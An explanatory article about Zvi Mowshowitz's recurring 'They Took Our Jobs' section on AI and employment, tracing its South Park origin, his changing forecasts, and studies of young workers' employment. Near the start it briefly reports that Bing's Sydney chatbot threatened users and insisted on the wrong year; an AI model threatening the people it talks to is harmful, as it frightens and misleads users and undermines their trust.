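# "They Took Our Jobs": Zvi Mowshowitz's Running Section on AI and Employment

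## Where the heading comes from and how Mowshowitz uses it

"They Took Our Jobs" is the heading the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz uses for news and arguments about artificial intelligence and employment. It recurs in the long weekly roundup of AI news that he publishes on his Substack, Don't Worry About the Vase, and cross-posts to LessWrong, a forum whose members write about rationality and the dangers of AI. The heading reflects an old worry that machines will do people's work for less money and leave them with no other way to earn a living.

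Mowshowitz's background is outside academic economics. He played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, co-founded and ran the medical research firm MetaMed, and worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

The roundup began in late February 2023. Microsoft had just added a new chatbot, codenamed Sydney, to its search engine Bing, and users were posting conversations in which it threatened them, insisted that the year was 2022, or said it loved them. In *AI #1* (2023), Mowshowitz collected these conversations and the week's other AI news, and warned readers that he was an amateur on this subject, as on every other. He left out most news more than a week old. He kept the format, and two weeks later he welcomed readers to "week three of the AI era".

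Many of the headings recur from week to week. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects practical uses of AI ("mundane utility" is his phrase for the ordinary usefulness of present systems, as distinct from their effect on humanity's survival). "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" covers fakes, bots and scams, and "The Lighter Side" closes the post with jokes. The first table of contents listed only the headings. By the fourth roundup, in March 2023, Mowshowitz was adding a short remark, here called the tagline, after each one. Since only the tagline changes, he usually uses it to hint at his view of the week's items.

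### The catchphrase

The phrase comes from "Goobacks", an episode of the animated series South Park that Comedy Central first broadcast on April 28, 2004. People from an overpopulated, desperately poor future, the year 3045, come through a portal to the present looking for work. Even tiny wages in the present will feed a family in their own time, so they work for almost nothing. The show's four boys, who had been shoveling snow for pocket money, find that the newcomers have already cleared every driveway on the street. Adults all over town lose their jobs the same way.

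At a meeting of the unemployed, a construction worker named Darryl Weathers complains that he and his colleagues worked hard to raise their pay to a living wage and are now losing it. Others agree. Each complaint ends with the cry "They took our jobs!", which becomes the group's slogan and grows more slurred until it is barely recognizable. The workers decide to turn gay en masse so that the newcomers from the future will have no ancestors. Stan, one of the boys, proposes improving the future instead so that nobody needs to leave it. The town tries this and the newcomers begin to fade away, but the boys remark that the work is even gayer than the men's plan. Stan apologizes, and the men happily return to their own plan.

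Trey Parker, who wrote and directed the episode, was satirizing the American argument over illegal immigration, and he mocked both camps. Stan's father Randy sympathizes with the newcomers until one of them takes his job, and then he becomes the protesters' spokesman. The protesters slur their words, but they are right that the newcomers took their jobs, and unemployment in the town is massive. Parker ridicules them for chanting instead of thinking, and for their remedy. Someone who borrows the line can therefore laugh at people who fear for their jobs without implying that the fear is mistaken.

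The episode fits AI closely because the rival workers come from the future and work for very little pay. Mowshowitz did not make this parallel explicit when he adopted the phrase.

### The first use, and the nearest thing to an explanation

The heading first appeared in *AI #1*, the first roundup in the series, with an exclamation mark, as "They Took Our Jobs!". The second roundup had no such section, but the heading returned in the third, fourth and fifth.

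In that first section Mowshowitz neither mentions South Park nor explains the joke. He finds the whole conversation odd because people have not settled whether a job is a benefit or a cost, and he gives a nine-entry list for each view. The list of benefits includes producing useful things, earning a decent living, building good habits and not sitting around feeling useless. Its last entry is that people get to brag about having created jobs. The list of costs includes needing more work for the same output, spending most of a life on meaningless tasks, and doing work that consists of zero-sum competition or of extracting resources from others.

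People who complain that "they took our jobs" are thinking only of the first list. Mowshowitz considered the complaint in parts. He thought AI was simply good news to the extent that it let people have the same goods and services for less effort. That left two objections: the services might be worse, and the jobs would be gone. He was optimistic about services, especially for the poor, who he thought would do better with AI doctors and lawyers than with human ones at $600 an hour. He began his discussion of jobs with history, in which automation had eliminated some work and other work had replaced it. He asked, "Will this time be different?" and noted that many people say it will, as many always do.

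He then supposed that it would be different. He argued that labor would get cheaper in real terms, but that the cost of living would also fall and total wealth would rise. That would partly reverse what economists call cost disease, in which pay rises even in work that has not become more productive, because employers there have to compete for staff with industries that have. Cost disease is why child care and string quartets are so expensive. Because unemployment was already near its minimum, Mowshowitz inferred that there must be a lot of work people want done but cannot afford, and that displaced workers could do it. He wrote that he became more optimistic the more he thought about this. But the argument works only if prices fall roughly as fast as pay, and he gave no reason to expect that they would.

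### Some economic terms

The debate under the heading uses the term "AI exposure" for an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much people already use it to do. High exposure need not mean fewer jobs. Mowshowitz's example in *AI #1* was programming. Every company he had worked for that employed software engineers had more work for them than they had time to do. He thought the coding assistant Copilot would already make him more than 20% faster, and that if everyone's coding sped up by half, he would probably spend more hours coding because more projects would be worth doing. Whether an exposed occupation shrinks depends on how much more of its product people want when it becomes cheaper.

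The other terms concern who does which work. Suppose that in an hour Ana can write six reports or process twelve forms, while Ben can write one report or process six forms. Ana has an absolute advantage in both tasks, meaning she is faster at each. But doing one task takes time from the other, and the value of the best alternative given up is the opportunity cost. Ana gives up half a report for each form she processes, while Ben gives up only a sixth of one. Ben therefore has a comparative advantage in forms, meaning his opportunity cost is lower than Ana's, even though he is slower at both tasks.

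Dividing the work this way increases their total output. If Ana and Ben each split an hour evenly between the tasks, together they finish three and a half reports and nine forms. If Ben does only forms while Ana spends 35 minutes on reports and 25 on forms, they finish the same number of reports and eleven forms. Economists often cite this principle as a reason to expect that people will still have work to do beside machines that outperform them. But the arithmetic doesn't guarantee Ben a subsistence wage, which is enough pay to cover food, shelter and other necessities, and Mowshowitz's doubts about long-run wages start from this point.

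### Whom the joke is on

Mowshowitz first aimed the line at the public. In the second roundup, he responded to a poll about which tasks people would want AI to do by writing "They took our jobs!" and adding that he could see no other reasoning in the answers. The poll's figures for letting AI drive delivery trucks and for putting it in charge of military drones were nearly the same. Here he used the line much as Parker did, to describe people reacting by reflex instead of judging.

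A week later, in *AI #3* (2023), Mowshowitz used the heading for a reply to someone with the opposite view, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen had argued that AI cannot raise overall unemployment because regulation already makes AI illegal across most of the economy. Mowshowitz agreed that AI would probably not take all the jobs on balance, but his reason was that there is a backlog of work people would pay for if they could. He thought Andreessen's argument proved too much. The section therefore covers people who dismiss the danger as well as those who fear it.

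The first tagline for the jobs section, in the contents list of Mowshowitz's *AI #4* (2023), is "Brief speculations on employment impacts". This is a plain label, and any humor comes from placing such a dry description after the shouted heading.

A week later, in *AI #5* (2023), Mowshowitz had found the tone. The tagline is "Maybe you should have bought the insurance." It refers to the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for a policy that would pay workers if robots took most jobs. Hanson called it Robots-Took-Most-Jobs insurance, and Mowshowitz renamed it They Took Our Jobs Insurance. The tagline is written as if the jobs were already gone and the worker were to blame for not preparing, although the insurance was only an idea and nobody could have bought it. The more likely target of the joke is people who think a financial product could take care of the problem, rather than the worker it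 seems to mock, because Mowshowitz doubts in the item itself that the scheme would do much good. He argues that it would be hard to fund and to define, and that a single payout would not protect anyone from a society that mass unemployment had changed for the worse.

That tagline was Mowshowitz's gloomiest joke of the month, not a forecast. His opinions in the same section of *AI #5* were fairly relaxed, and he repeated that he expected a lot more employment in software engineering, not less.

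By May 2024 companies were announcing that AI had let them cut back, and Mowshowitz questioned their motives. The tagline in *AI #63* (2024) is "Or are we pretending this to help the stock price?" It continues the heading but shifts the speaker from workers ("our jobs") to executives (the "we" who may be pretending). It refers to a report that the oil company BP needed 70% fewer outside coders because of AI, according to its chief executive. Mowshowitz also quoted a reply from the investor Paul Graham, who was careful not to call the claim false and pointed out only that the heads of unglamorous companies have a strong incentive to play up their use of AI. Mowshowitz added no comment under the item, so his only verdict is the question in the tagline.

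### Where the section sits

Mowshowitz places the jobs section well apart from his discussion of extinction. In *AI #3* he said the roundup was settling into a structure of current developments, then "not destroying all value in the universe", then jokes, though he admitted that the first two overlap. Jobs went into the first group. *AI #6*, from April 2023, followed the same order "as per usual", with capabilities first, existential dangers next and fun at the end. The later roundup in the table below has no stated division, but the jobs section still comes early, among the items on everyday use.

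| Roundup | Place of the jobs section | Sections on safety and extinction | Tagline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI #1*, February 2023 | 12th of 20 | 16 to 20 | none |
| *AI #4*, March 2023 | 17th of 33 | 24 to 32 | "Brief speculations on employment impacts" |
| *AI #5*, March 2023 | 8th of 31 | 24 to 30 | "Maybe you should have bought the insurance" |
| *AI #63*, May 2024 | 8th of 18 | no marked group; regulation and risk come late | "Or are we pretending this to help the stock price?" |

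The safety sections in the early roundups carry Mowshowitz's awkward label "NotKillEveryoneism". He complained in *AI #1* that people usually used "AI safety" to mean stopping a chatbot from saying something racist, and he wanted a term that could only refer to AI killing everyone.

This arrangement matters for understanding the jokes. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz said he was optimistic about employment, then wrote a few sections later that a sufficiently capable artificial general intelligence, a system able to do every kind of intellectual work, would by default kill everybody. He could hold both opinions because the first was about AI as a tool that people own and direct, in a world that otherwise carries on. He links the two subjects at the end of the insurance item in *AI #5*, where he remarks that such a policy "helps little" against the risk of everyone dying.

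## What the weekly section has reported since 2023

Most items under the heading are short. Mowshowitz links to a source, often a post on the social network X, and adds a comment of one line to several paragraphs. His numbered roundups reached 197 on December 3, 2026. The items below come from about a dozen roundups spread over the period, enough to show how he argues but too few to measure how often he covers a given topic.

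Mowshowitz chooses the items himself. In *AI #196* (2026), his Thanksgiving roundup, he was thankful that readers trust him to "curate" information for them. A weekly digest also favors what is new, so it covers an announcement of job cuts but not a company that hires as many people as it did last year.

He has also changed what he files under the heading. By January 2026 there was so much news about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and its companion Cowork that in *AI #151* (2026) he moved all of it to separate posts. This took much of the news about automating programming out of the roundup just as the amount of that news was growing. In *AI #194* (2026), from a November week dominated by a new Claude model and a scandal at Nvidia, the jobs heading is missing from its usual place in the contents. The size of the section is therefore poor evidence of how many people lost work.

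### Layoffs and hiring

The clearest case of Mowshowitz doubting a company's account is still his tagline about BP and its outside coders. He questions the motive for the claim, but an executive with a good reason to boast can also be right. Even if the claim was true, the coders may not have lost their jobs, since their own employers may have moved them to other clients.

By late 2025 the same difficulty applied to much larger numbers. MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reported over 150,000 layoffs that October, the worst October in more than two decades, with about 50,000 attributed to AI, though the second figure may be a total for the year so far. The research group thought it was too soon to tell how much AI was to blame, despite what companies were announcing.

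Layoffs may be the wrong measure of AI's effect on jobs. In March 2023 Mowshowitz raised the possibility that companies would fire nobody at first, but would stop replacing people who left. He noted that workers would feel the lack of openings before any wave of firing, but that everyone would at least have some time to adjust.

In *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, an Associated Press report, Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) write that about 7.1% of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates were unemployed. Graduates in philosophy and art history were more likely to have work. The reporters give AI as only one of the causes. Huge numbers of students had enrolled during the coding boom, and software job postings on Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

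Some recent items describe plans that would need very few people. *AI #193* (November 2026) links to a report that the network equipment maker Cisco wants a team of two to rewrite 98% of its old code within two years. The lead has four weeks and unlimited use of AI to show that he can do it. How many jobs this would eliminate is unclear, because companies often leave old code alone for decades when rewriting it is expensive, and Cisco might never have hired a bigger team.

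The same roundup has an anecdote about why adoption is slow. Ryan Petersen, who runs the freight company Flexport, asked a large European logistics firm how it was using AI. The firm said it couldn't because of German works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees. Petersen found this weird because he had asked about using AI, not cutting headcount, but the firm had evidently treated the two as the same question. Two other people Mowshowitz quotes there thought adoption was still very early. Samuel Hammond estimated that roughly half of the Fortune 500 had adopted AI, with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he still occasionally met Fortune 100 companies with no coding agents at all.

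### Forecasts

Executives have predicted much bigger losses than these. Brian Merchant (2026), in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, pointed out in September that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had been forecasting mass job loss for three years. Merchant, a critic of the industry, thinks the crisis has arrived only in a sense, because AI is mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. His complaint about the timing is fair, but it does not refute a forecast whose deadline hasn't passed.

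Mowshowitz is more likely to complain that a forecast is too mild. In February 2026 he discussed Jan Tegze's warning that AI agents will replace most workers because the agents are cheaper. Tegze dismisses the usual advice (get better at using AI, deepen your expertise, lean on soft skills) as stalling. He recommends finding work that AI has only just made possible, and says this "buys you three to five years", after which the worker will see the next change coming.

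Mowshowitz thought this was far too hopeful. He argued that there are few such openings, that AI will take the new job just as it took the old one, and that foreseeing the next change does not guarantee you a place in it. He also found the advice inconsistent. Being the best user of AI and being the first to find new uses for it are the same competition with other people, which is easy now only because most of them aren't trying.

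In the same section he disputed the economist Adam Ozimek's argument that many jobs will survive because customers want a human touch. Ozimek observed that musicians and food service workers still have jobs that machines could do, and that the United States still has 67,500 travel agents and half a million insurance sales agents. Mowshowitz did not think the travel agents helped Ozimek's case, presumably because there were many more of them before people booked flights online. He added that even if the argument held for some tasks, it would not show that the threat to work is overrated.

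If the labor market does get into trouble, Ozimek's fallback is a wage subsidy. The government would pay part of each worker's wage, so employers would hire more people. Mowshowitz expected logistical and incentive problems, but his main objection was that in a heavily automated economy, demand for workers would depend little on whether a person cost $20 or $50 an hour. He argued that employers would pay either rate for someone who added something and wouldn't want someone who added nothing even for free.

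This fits badly with his 2023 argument about a backlog of work, which implied that cheaper labor would lead to much more hiring. In 2026 he expected it to lead to hardly any. The two views are compatible if AI has taken over the backlog too, which seems to be what he had in mind. But then his 2023 optimism held only until AI could do that work, a limit he did not mention at the time.

Later in February 2026 he rejected the claim that permanent unemployment of 35% would be the worst possible outcome. (US unemployment reached about 25% in the Great Depression.) He thought 35% was obviously worse than 20% but better than 50%, and that 100% would be the worst. If automation stopped at 35% unemployment, he had "every confidence" that the country would make the necessary adjustments, including redistribution.

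Two readers disagreed. One argued that 100% unemployment might mean a society that no longer needs work, while 35% leaves every third person chronically unemployed in a society that still does. The other expected politicians to mishandle 35% as they had mishandled the Rust Belt, where industries moved overseas and the workers stayed behind. That reader thought only about 75% would force politicians to act. The second argument is better, because at 35% most voters still have jobs and may not want to pay for the people who don't. But Mowshowitz's ranking is about how much harm the unemployment does, and his readers were mostly making a point about politics.

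### Tests, studies and statistics

Software engineering is the occupation that comes up most. In April 2024 Mowshowitz covered a dispute over Devin, which its makers had advertised as an AI software engineer. In the company's demonstration, Devin appeared to complete an Upwork freelancing job. A critic who reviewed the demonstration in a video said that Devin had not delivered what the client asked for, that nobody had paid for the work, and that much of the work was fixing bugs in Devin's own code. Mowshowitz found this convincing, and added that much of the difficulty in such a job is working out what the client needs, which the demonstration had skipped. He still thought Devin was a very early attempt at something real.

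The point about clients applies to better tests too. In October 2025, in *AI #136*, Mowshowitz called GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on real-world work tasks, the most important new benchmark in a while. But someone has already decided what each task is, so even if an AI scores highly, there can still be plenty of work for the people who decide.

His view of lawyers is similar. In 2023 he had hoped to see cheap AI substitutes for them. By February 2026 he thought AI could not yet be a lawyer in the full sense, but could do more and more of a lawyer's tasks. This could speed up lawyers, which might mean more legal work at lower prices, or let clients who know their situation manage without one, which would mean fewer lawyers. A reader replied the following week that lawyers have good reasons to be confused about AI, since one database listed about 900 cases in a single year in which court filings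 contained invented citations. The reader added that nobody hears about the good AI briefs because the lawyers who write them have every reason to keep quiet.

Mowshowitz often complains that academic studies do not apply to current AI. In February 2026 he dismissed one on health advice as useless for this reason, saying the researchers had either taken too long to publish or known too little. The complaint is a reasonable objection to claims about what AI can do now. It works less well against research on employment, which has to be slow because researchers must wait to see whether people lose or keep their jobs.

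Mowshowitz has also criticized economists. In November 2025, he introduced the jobs section of *AI #143* with the complaint that their models don't match reality. Two months later, *AI #151* described productivity as growing remarkably fast, as you would expect if companies were producing more with the same number of people.

But other things could also explain it. In February readers argued over whether AI was the reason GDP was rising while statisticians were revising job growth down. One reader listed other possible causes, including longer hours, ordinary investment, better organization, government spending and inflation. Inflation can't be a cause if the figures are for real GDP, which is already adjusted for price rises, but the others are harder to rule out. The same reader guessed that AI's help to companies outside the AI industry accounted for about a tenth of growth in 2025.

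In March 2023, Mowshowitz polled his followers on a question about automated service and gave a different answer from most of them. He said self-checkout had made his life slightly worse. He has more money than time and would rather pay for a cashier, but stores now let the cashier lines grow so that people will use the machines. He accepted that the world could still be better off with self-checkout, and he liked good customer service chatbots.

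### Workers' own accounts

Personal accounts show how work is changing before statistics can, but they come from the people most eager to tell them. In February 2026 Mowshowitz linked to an essay by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who told a general audience that AI had already largely taken over his job and would take over theirs. Mowshowitz compared the style to "Twitter slop" but did not dispute the content. Shumer builds AI products, so his work is unusually easy for AI to do, and he benefits when people are impressed by AI.

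A reader gave a more modest account in the comments on *AI #115*, from May 2025. They estimated that productivity at a lab where they had once worked could rise by a factor of 1.7, and said the effect on employment would depend on demand.

If the lab's customers want the same amount as before, it needs only 1/1.7 of its staff, or 59%. If they want 70% more, it needs all of its staff. Suppose the price falls in proportion to the labor required, and demand has a constant elasticity ε, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about ε%. Employment then changes by a factor of 1.7^(ε − 1). With ε at 0.5 the lab loses 23% of its jobs, and with ε at 1.5 it gains 30%. When Mowshowitz forecast in 2023 that there would be more jobs in software engineering, he was in effect predicting that ε for software is above 1.

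Jack Zemke, a computer science graduate interviewed by Hollingsworth and Forster, shows what Tegze's advice looks like in practice. He sent out hundreds of applications, and most got no answer. Days before graduating, he met someone from a civil engineering firm who wanted an "evangelist" for AI. He spent a year there before joining an AI startup in the summer of 2026. He found work that AI had only just created, in a field he describes as a "total frenzy" in which people keep getting laid off or leaving.

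### How his expectations changed

In April 2024, a year after his optimistic forecasts, Mowshowitz was still not very worried about the short run. He wrote that people who feared for their jobs were right that nobody was doing much to protect them, but "too worried about such outcomes in the near term". That week he quoted the journalist Timothy Lee, who was struggling to find any example of AI transforming the wider economy.

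By February 2026 he had made his optimism conditional, allowing that a large share of people might keep their jobs, but only if AI stopped improving or enough customers insisted on human workers. In November, in *AI #195* (2026), he wrote that AI "capable of all remote work" might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed them down, but also that it might not.

The change is clearest in software, where he had once forecast growth. In *AI #197* (December 3, 2026), he introduced the jobs section by saying that it might not be a great time to major in computer science. This falls short of reversing his forecast, because an industry can grow while having less use for beginners. *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, an undated column from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the industry is fine. It describes hiring of software engineers as strong, with US unemployment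 at 4.3%.

His expectations have followed AI's abilities more than the labor statistics, which have changed much less. The economist Jed Kolko reported in EconoFact's *EFChats Transcript Kolko Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (July 2026) that careful comparisons of jobs, places and people more and less affected by AI mostly showed no meaningful difference in how they were doing. Mowshowitz would not find this very reassuring, since he expects the big effects to come from systems that don't exist yet.

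He also thinks that other people change their minds too easily. In February 2026 he mocked commentators who had pushed their forecasts for human-level AI back to 2035 because GPT-5 disappointed them, then moved them up to within one to three years when better models came out. He argued that none of those models should have been much of a surprise. His own shift on jobs is harder to check, because the 35% was a hypothetical and he doesn't commit to an unemployment rate and a date in any of these items.

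## Whether AI is already costing young workers jobs

Mowshowitz has been more definite about the present, particularly about whether AI is already making it harder for young people to find work. His August 2025 post on that question, *Are They Starting To Take Our Jobs?*, opens with a three-part answer.

Mowshowitz thinks AI has "definitely" made any given job harder to find and land, because automated applications are flooding the market, most of all in software. He thinks it has "probably" reduced employment in the sectors where it is automating work. He says only "maybe" about the total number of jobs, because AI should also be raising employment in work it can't do yet, and there is so much of that work that a small percentage gain could outweigh the losses.

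A graduate who sends out hundreds of applications and hears nothing can't tell which of these problems is to blame. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 1,000 openings. If each person sends ten applications, one in ten succeeds. If AI lets each person send 200, only one in 200 succeeds, though there are as many jobs as before. The harm arises because employers can't properly read 200 applications for each opening, so they hire late, hire badly or ask their friends.

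Mowshowitz is most confident about hiring but offers little evidence for it beyond "by all reports". A reader recruiting junior engineers for a radio telescope project provided some, while stressing that it was an anecdote. A listing that would have drawn fewer than a hundred résumés a couple of years earlier now drew thousands, 90% of the candidates the team contacted never replied, and only friends of friends were working out. If this is typical, graduates without connections would be hurt most.

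### The Stanford payroll study

Mowshowitz was responding to a new study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The journalist Derek Thompson had thought the debate was settled and that AI probably wasn't costing young workers jobs, but the study made him reconsider in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*. Mowshowitz replied that it had always been absurd to call the debate settled. He didn't think the earlier arguments or the new one should make anyone confident.

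Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They limited their sample to full-time workers at firms with records for every month since January 2021. This left between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25. The government's monthly Current Population Survey covers roughly 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to track young workers by occupation. Because the Stanford sample was so much larger, Mowshowitz believed its results over a conflicting Financial Times analysis.

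The economists measured AI exposure with a score by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, for which GPT-4 rated the tasks in each occupation. A task gets one point if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and half a point if the model would need extra software. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks. They then sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. Software developers and customer service agents are in the most exposed group, while health aides are near the bottom.

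The first version of the study reported a 13% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, "even after controlling for firm-level shocks". For this control, the economists modeled the number of young workers that firm *f* employs in exposure group *q* in month *t* as

exp(a_fq + b_ft + c_qt)

The first term accounts for each firm's usual mix of occupations. The second accounts for anything that affects the whole firm that month, such as a lost customer or a costlier loan. The third, the main result, measures how employment in each exposure group changed relative to the least exposed group. But the second term can't remove a shock that hits only some occupations within a firm. If many firms decided in the same year that they had too many programmers, the result would look the same as an effect of AI.

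The 13% decline is relative to the least exposed young workers, so it does not mean that 13% of the most exposed lost their jobs. If a firm's least exposed young staff grew from 100 to 110, its most exposed young staff would have gone from 100 to about 96. Mowshowitz similarly wrote that the 13% could reflect an 11% fall in some areas and an offsetting 2% rise in other, larger areas. A reader thought the 11% should have been 15%, but Mowshowitz's arithmetic is right, because 0.89 divided by 1.02 is about 0.87.

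However, a 2% gain can cancel an 11% loss only if the growing areas are more than five times as large as the shrinking ones, and among young workers they are smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026, revised August) found that the two most exposed groups had 57% of the jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in November 2022. By June 2026 those jobs had fallen by about 11%, while the other 43% had grown by about 10%. Total employment for the age group fell 1.9%, so growth elsewhere offset roughly two-thirds of the loss. Nobody knows how much of that growth AI caused. Employment rose in every older age group over the same period, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40.

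The decline came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Those already in these jobs left or lost them less often than before. In March 2023 Mowshowitz had suggested that companies might begin cutting staff by not replacing people who left. Trends in base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs. He attributed this to employers in different fields competing for the same workers, and to wages rarely falling.

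### Three versions and two measures

The headline figure has risen with each version, but the economists also changed how they calculate it.

| Version | Data through | Comparison for ages 22–25 | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Most exposed fifth of occupations against the least exposed, with firm controls | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | The same | 16% |
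| August 2026 | June 2026 | Two most exposed fifths against the other three, without firm controls | 19% |

The 19% gap comes from an 11% fall and a 10% rise (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By this newer measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points, not six, in eleven months.

The economists say they now prefer the simpler measure because it requires no modeling choices. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, gives another reason for caution about the old one. After they improved their data processing, the estimates with firm controls still pointed in the same direction but depended more on how they set up the model. The phrase about firm-level shocks is therefore weaker support for the 13% figure than it was when Mowshowitz quoted it.

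### When the decline began

Readers on LessWrong noticed that the decline in the charts seemed to start around October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and months before GPT-4. One of them didn't believe that GPT-3.5 could have had such an effect, or that whole industries had cut hiring in anticipation of better models. Others objected to the charts, which set every group's employment to 1 in late 2022. All the lines meet at that date, so a slow drift that began earlier can look like a sudden break. One reader got similar charts from a simple model in which hiring rises until 2021 and then falls. The people hired at the peak get older, so the youngest group shrinks while the older groups grow.

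Their suspicion about the date was largely right. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the economists reported that with firm-level controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They attributed the earlier decline at least partly to other factors. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that starts in 2024 than of one that starts in 2022, but the later date also removes part of the evidence that had impressed people in the charts.

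Pandemic over-hiring is one of those other factors. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, when much office work could continue from home, so some decline was to be expected afterwards. To estimate how much, the economists extended their data back to 2018. They found that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since dropped about 30 points. The drop had reversed the boom by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

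The economists argue that a correction should have stopped once it had undone the boom. This is a good argument, but in the same figures the relative decline averaged about five points a year both before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The case that AI caused the decline therefore depends on the decline having continued past the point where a correction should have stopped. Leaving out computer occupations, or technology firms, makes little difference to the result, so a correction in the tech industry alone can't explain it.

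Rising interest rates are the other common explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, and firms that expect higher borrowing costs may stop hiring beginners first. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When the economists controlled for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed groups only narrowed from 17.9 points to 17.8. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

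Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau also tested the interest-rate explanation, using government records of employers and their workers. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Tucker estimated that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment, but found no evidence that they explained the rapid fall in hiring. Tucker also found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, which supports the ADP findings with data from another source. But Tucker describes the drop in hiring as immediate, which is again hard to attribute to AI because few firms were using it that early.

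### The null result and the limits of the sample

Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, looked for the same effect and found almost no sign of it. In *AI and Jobs* (2025) they divided workers into five groups by AI exposure and followed their unemployment rates. Between 2022 and early 2025 the rate rose by 0.30 percentage points for the most exposed workers and by 0.94 for the least exposed. The most exposed workers weren't leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed occupations. Among young workers and recent graduates, unemployment was rising slowly whether or not their jobs were exposed.

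Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the work with five measures of exposure from four research papers, since any single measure might be wrong about which jobs AI affects. The results were broadly similar, though two measures showed slightly higher unemployment among exposed workers, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. One of these was the Eloundou score that the Stanford economists use. They noted that both measures relied on language models to rate the jobs, and joked that perhaps AI was telling us that AI is increasing unemployment. They also warned that exposed workers are better educated and better paid, so even a clear difference would not prove that AI was responsible.

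The two studies conflict less than their headlines do. Eckhardt and Goldschlag mostly studied unemployment among workers of all ages, and the Stanford economists agree that there is no widespread displacement. Unemployment may be the wrong measure for young people. A Federal Reserve analysis, *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found that the drop in employment came mainly from fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce. A student who would once have gone straight from college to a job but now stays on for another degree isn't counted as unemployed.

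Education is a more serious problem for the Stanford result. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted schooling, so employers may have become warier of recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. When the economists controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap fell to 9 points. In their other sample, of firms with records since 2021, the gap fell from 19 points to 6, too small to distinguish from zero.

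They don't think this settles the matter, because AI could be hurting graduates in particular. Language models are good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach. If that is why graduates are struggling, controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the more exposed jobs still did worse, so education can't be the whole explanation.

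ADP's customers may not resemble other employers. AEI's *Did the Canaries Just Die?* objected that they grow faster than average and that the original study dropped the nearly 30% of workers with no recorded job title. The 2026 revision fills in many of the missing titles, with little effect on the pattern. It also compares the ADP data with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data and 2.2 in the survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error includes zero. Recent changes to the survey's population weights explain part of the discrepancy, but a sixfold difference is still a strong reason not to apply the 19% to the whole country.

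The economists' best evidence that AI is reducing young workers' employment comes from Anthropic's data on whether people delegate tasks to its model Claude or work on them with it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people delegate, by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in delegation, and the effect was smaller for older workers. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern. Mowshowitz had highlighted it in the first version, and added that we should expect more full automation over time.

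The 2025 versions presented the findings as consistent with AI hurting entry-level workers. The 2026 abstract calls the findings "early, descriptive indicators" and says they are not causal estimates.

### Whether Mowshowitz was too easy on the study

One reader complained under the August 2025 post that Mowshowitz had scrutinized a study finding a large effect less than one in his previous post that found the opposite. The complaint is partly fair. Mowshowitz called the result "definitive" and thought the decline "far too fast and targeted" to have a cause other than AI. He wrote this right after quoting Chandar, one of the study's authors, as saying that AI did not cause all of it. He mentioned interest rates and over-hiring only as explanations people had been giving before the study came out. The speed of the decline was also a reason to doubt his conclusion, because few firms had adopted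 AI, but he didn't address this.

But he was cautious about the study. He told readers to check the scale of the charts, admitted that he didn't know for sure who was right, and explained why a 13% relative decline need not mean that work was harder to find. His overall verdict on automated sectors was only "probably". He also said that it had always seemed odd to him to think otherwise, which may be why he needed so little convincing from the study. It is reasonable to need less evidence for an effect you already expect, but the evidence is still worth testing, and his readers did more of that than he did. As a description of the effect, "targeted" has held up better than "fast".

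### The evidence in late 2026

The American labor market as a whole still looks healthy. The economist Noah Smith emphasized this in a Labor Day post, *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026). The share of prime-age Americans with jobs was near its record high, and software developers were a growing share of all workers. In a Census Bureau survey, most companies said AI had not changed their headcount, and among those that reported a change, more had grown than shrunk. Smith also cited research finding that people in jobs exposed to AI worry more about losing them but have not lost them more often.

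Most of this evidence is relevant to Mowshowitz's "Maybe", but very little of it is about young workers. The "prime-age" figures cover people aged 25 to 54, which excludes everyone in the Stanford group except the 25-year-olds. The software figure covers developers of all ages, and a study of job losses doesn't count people who never got a job.
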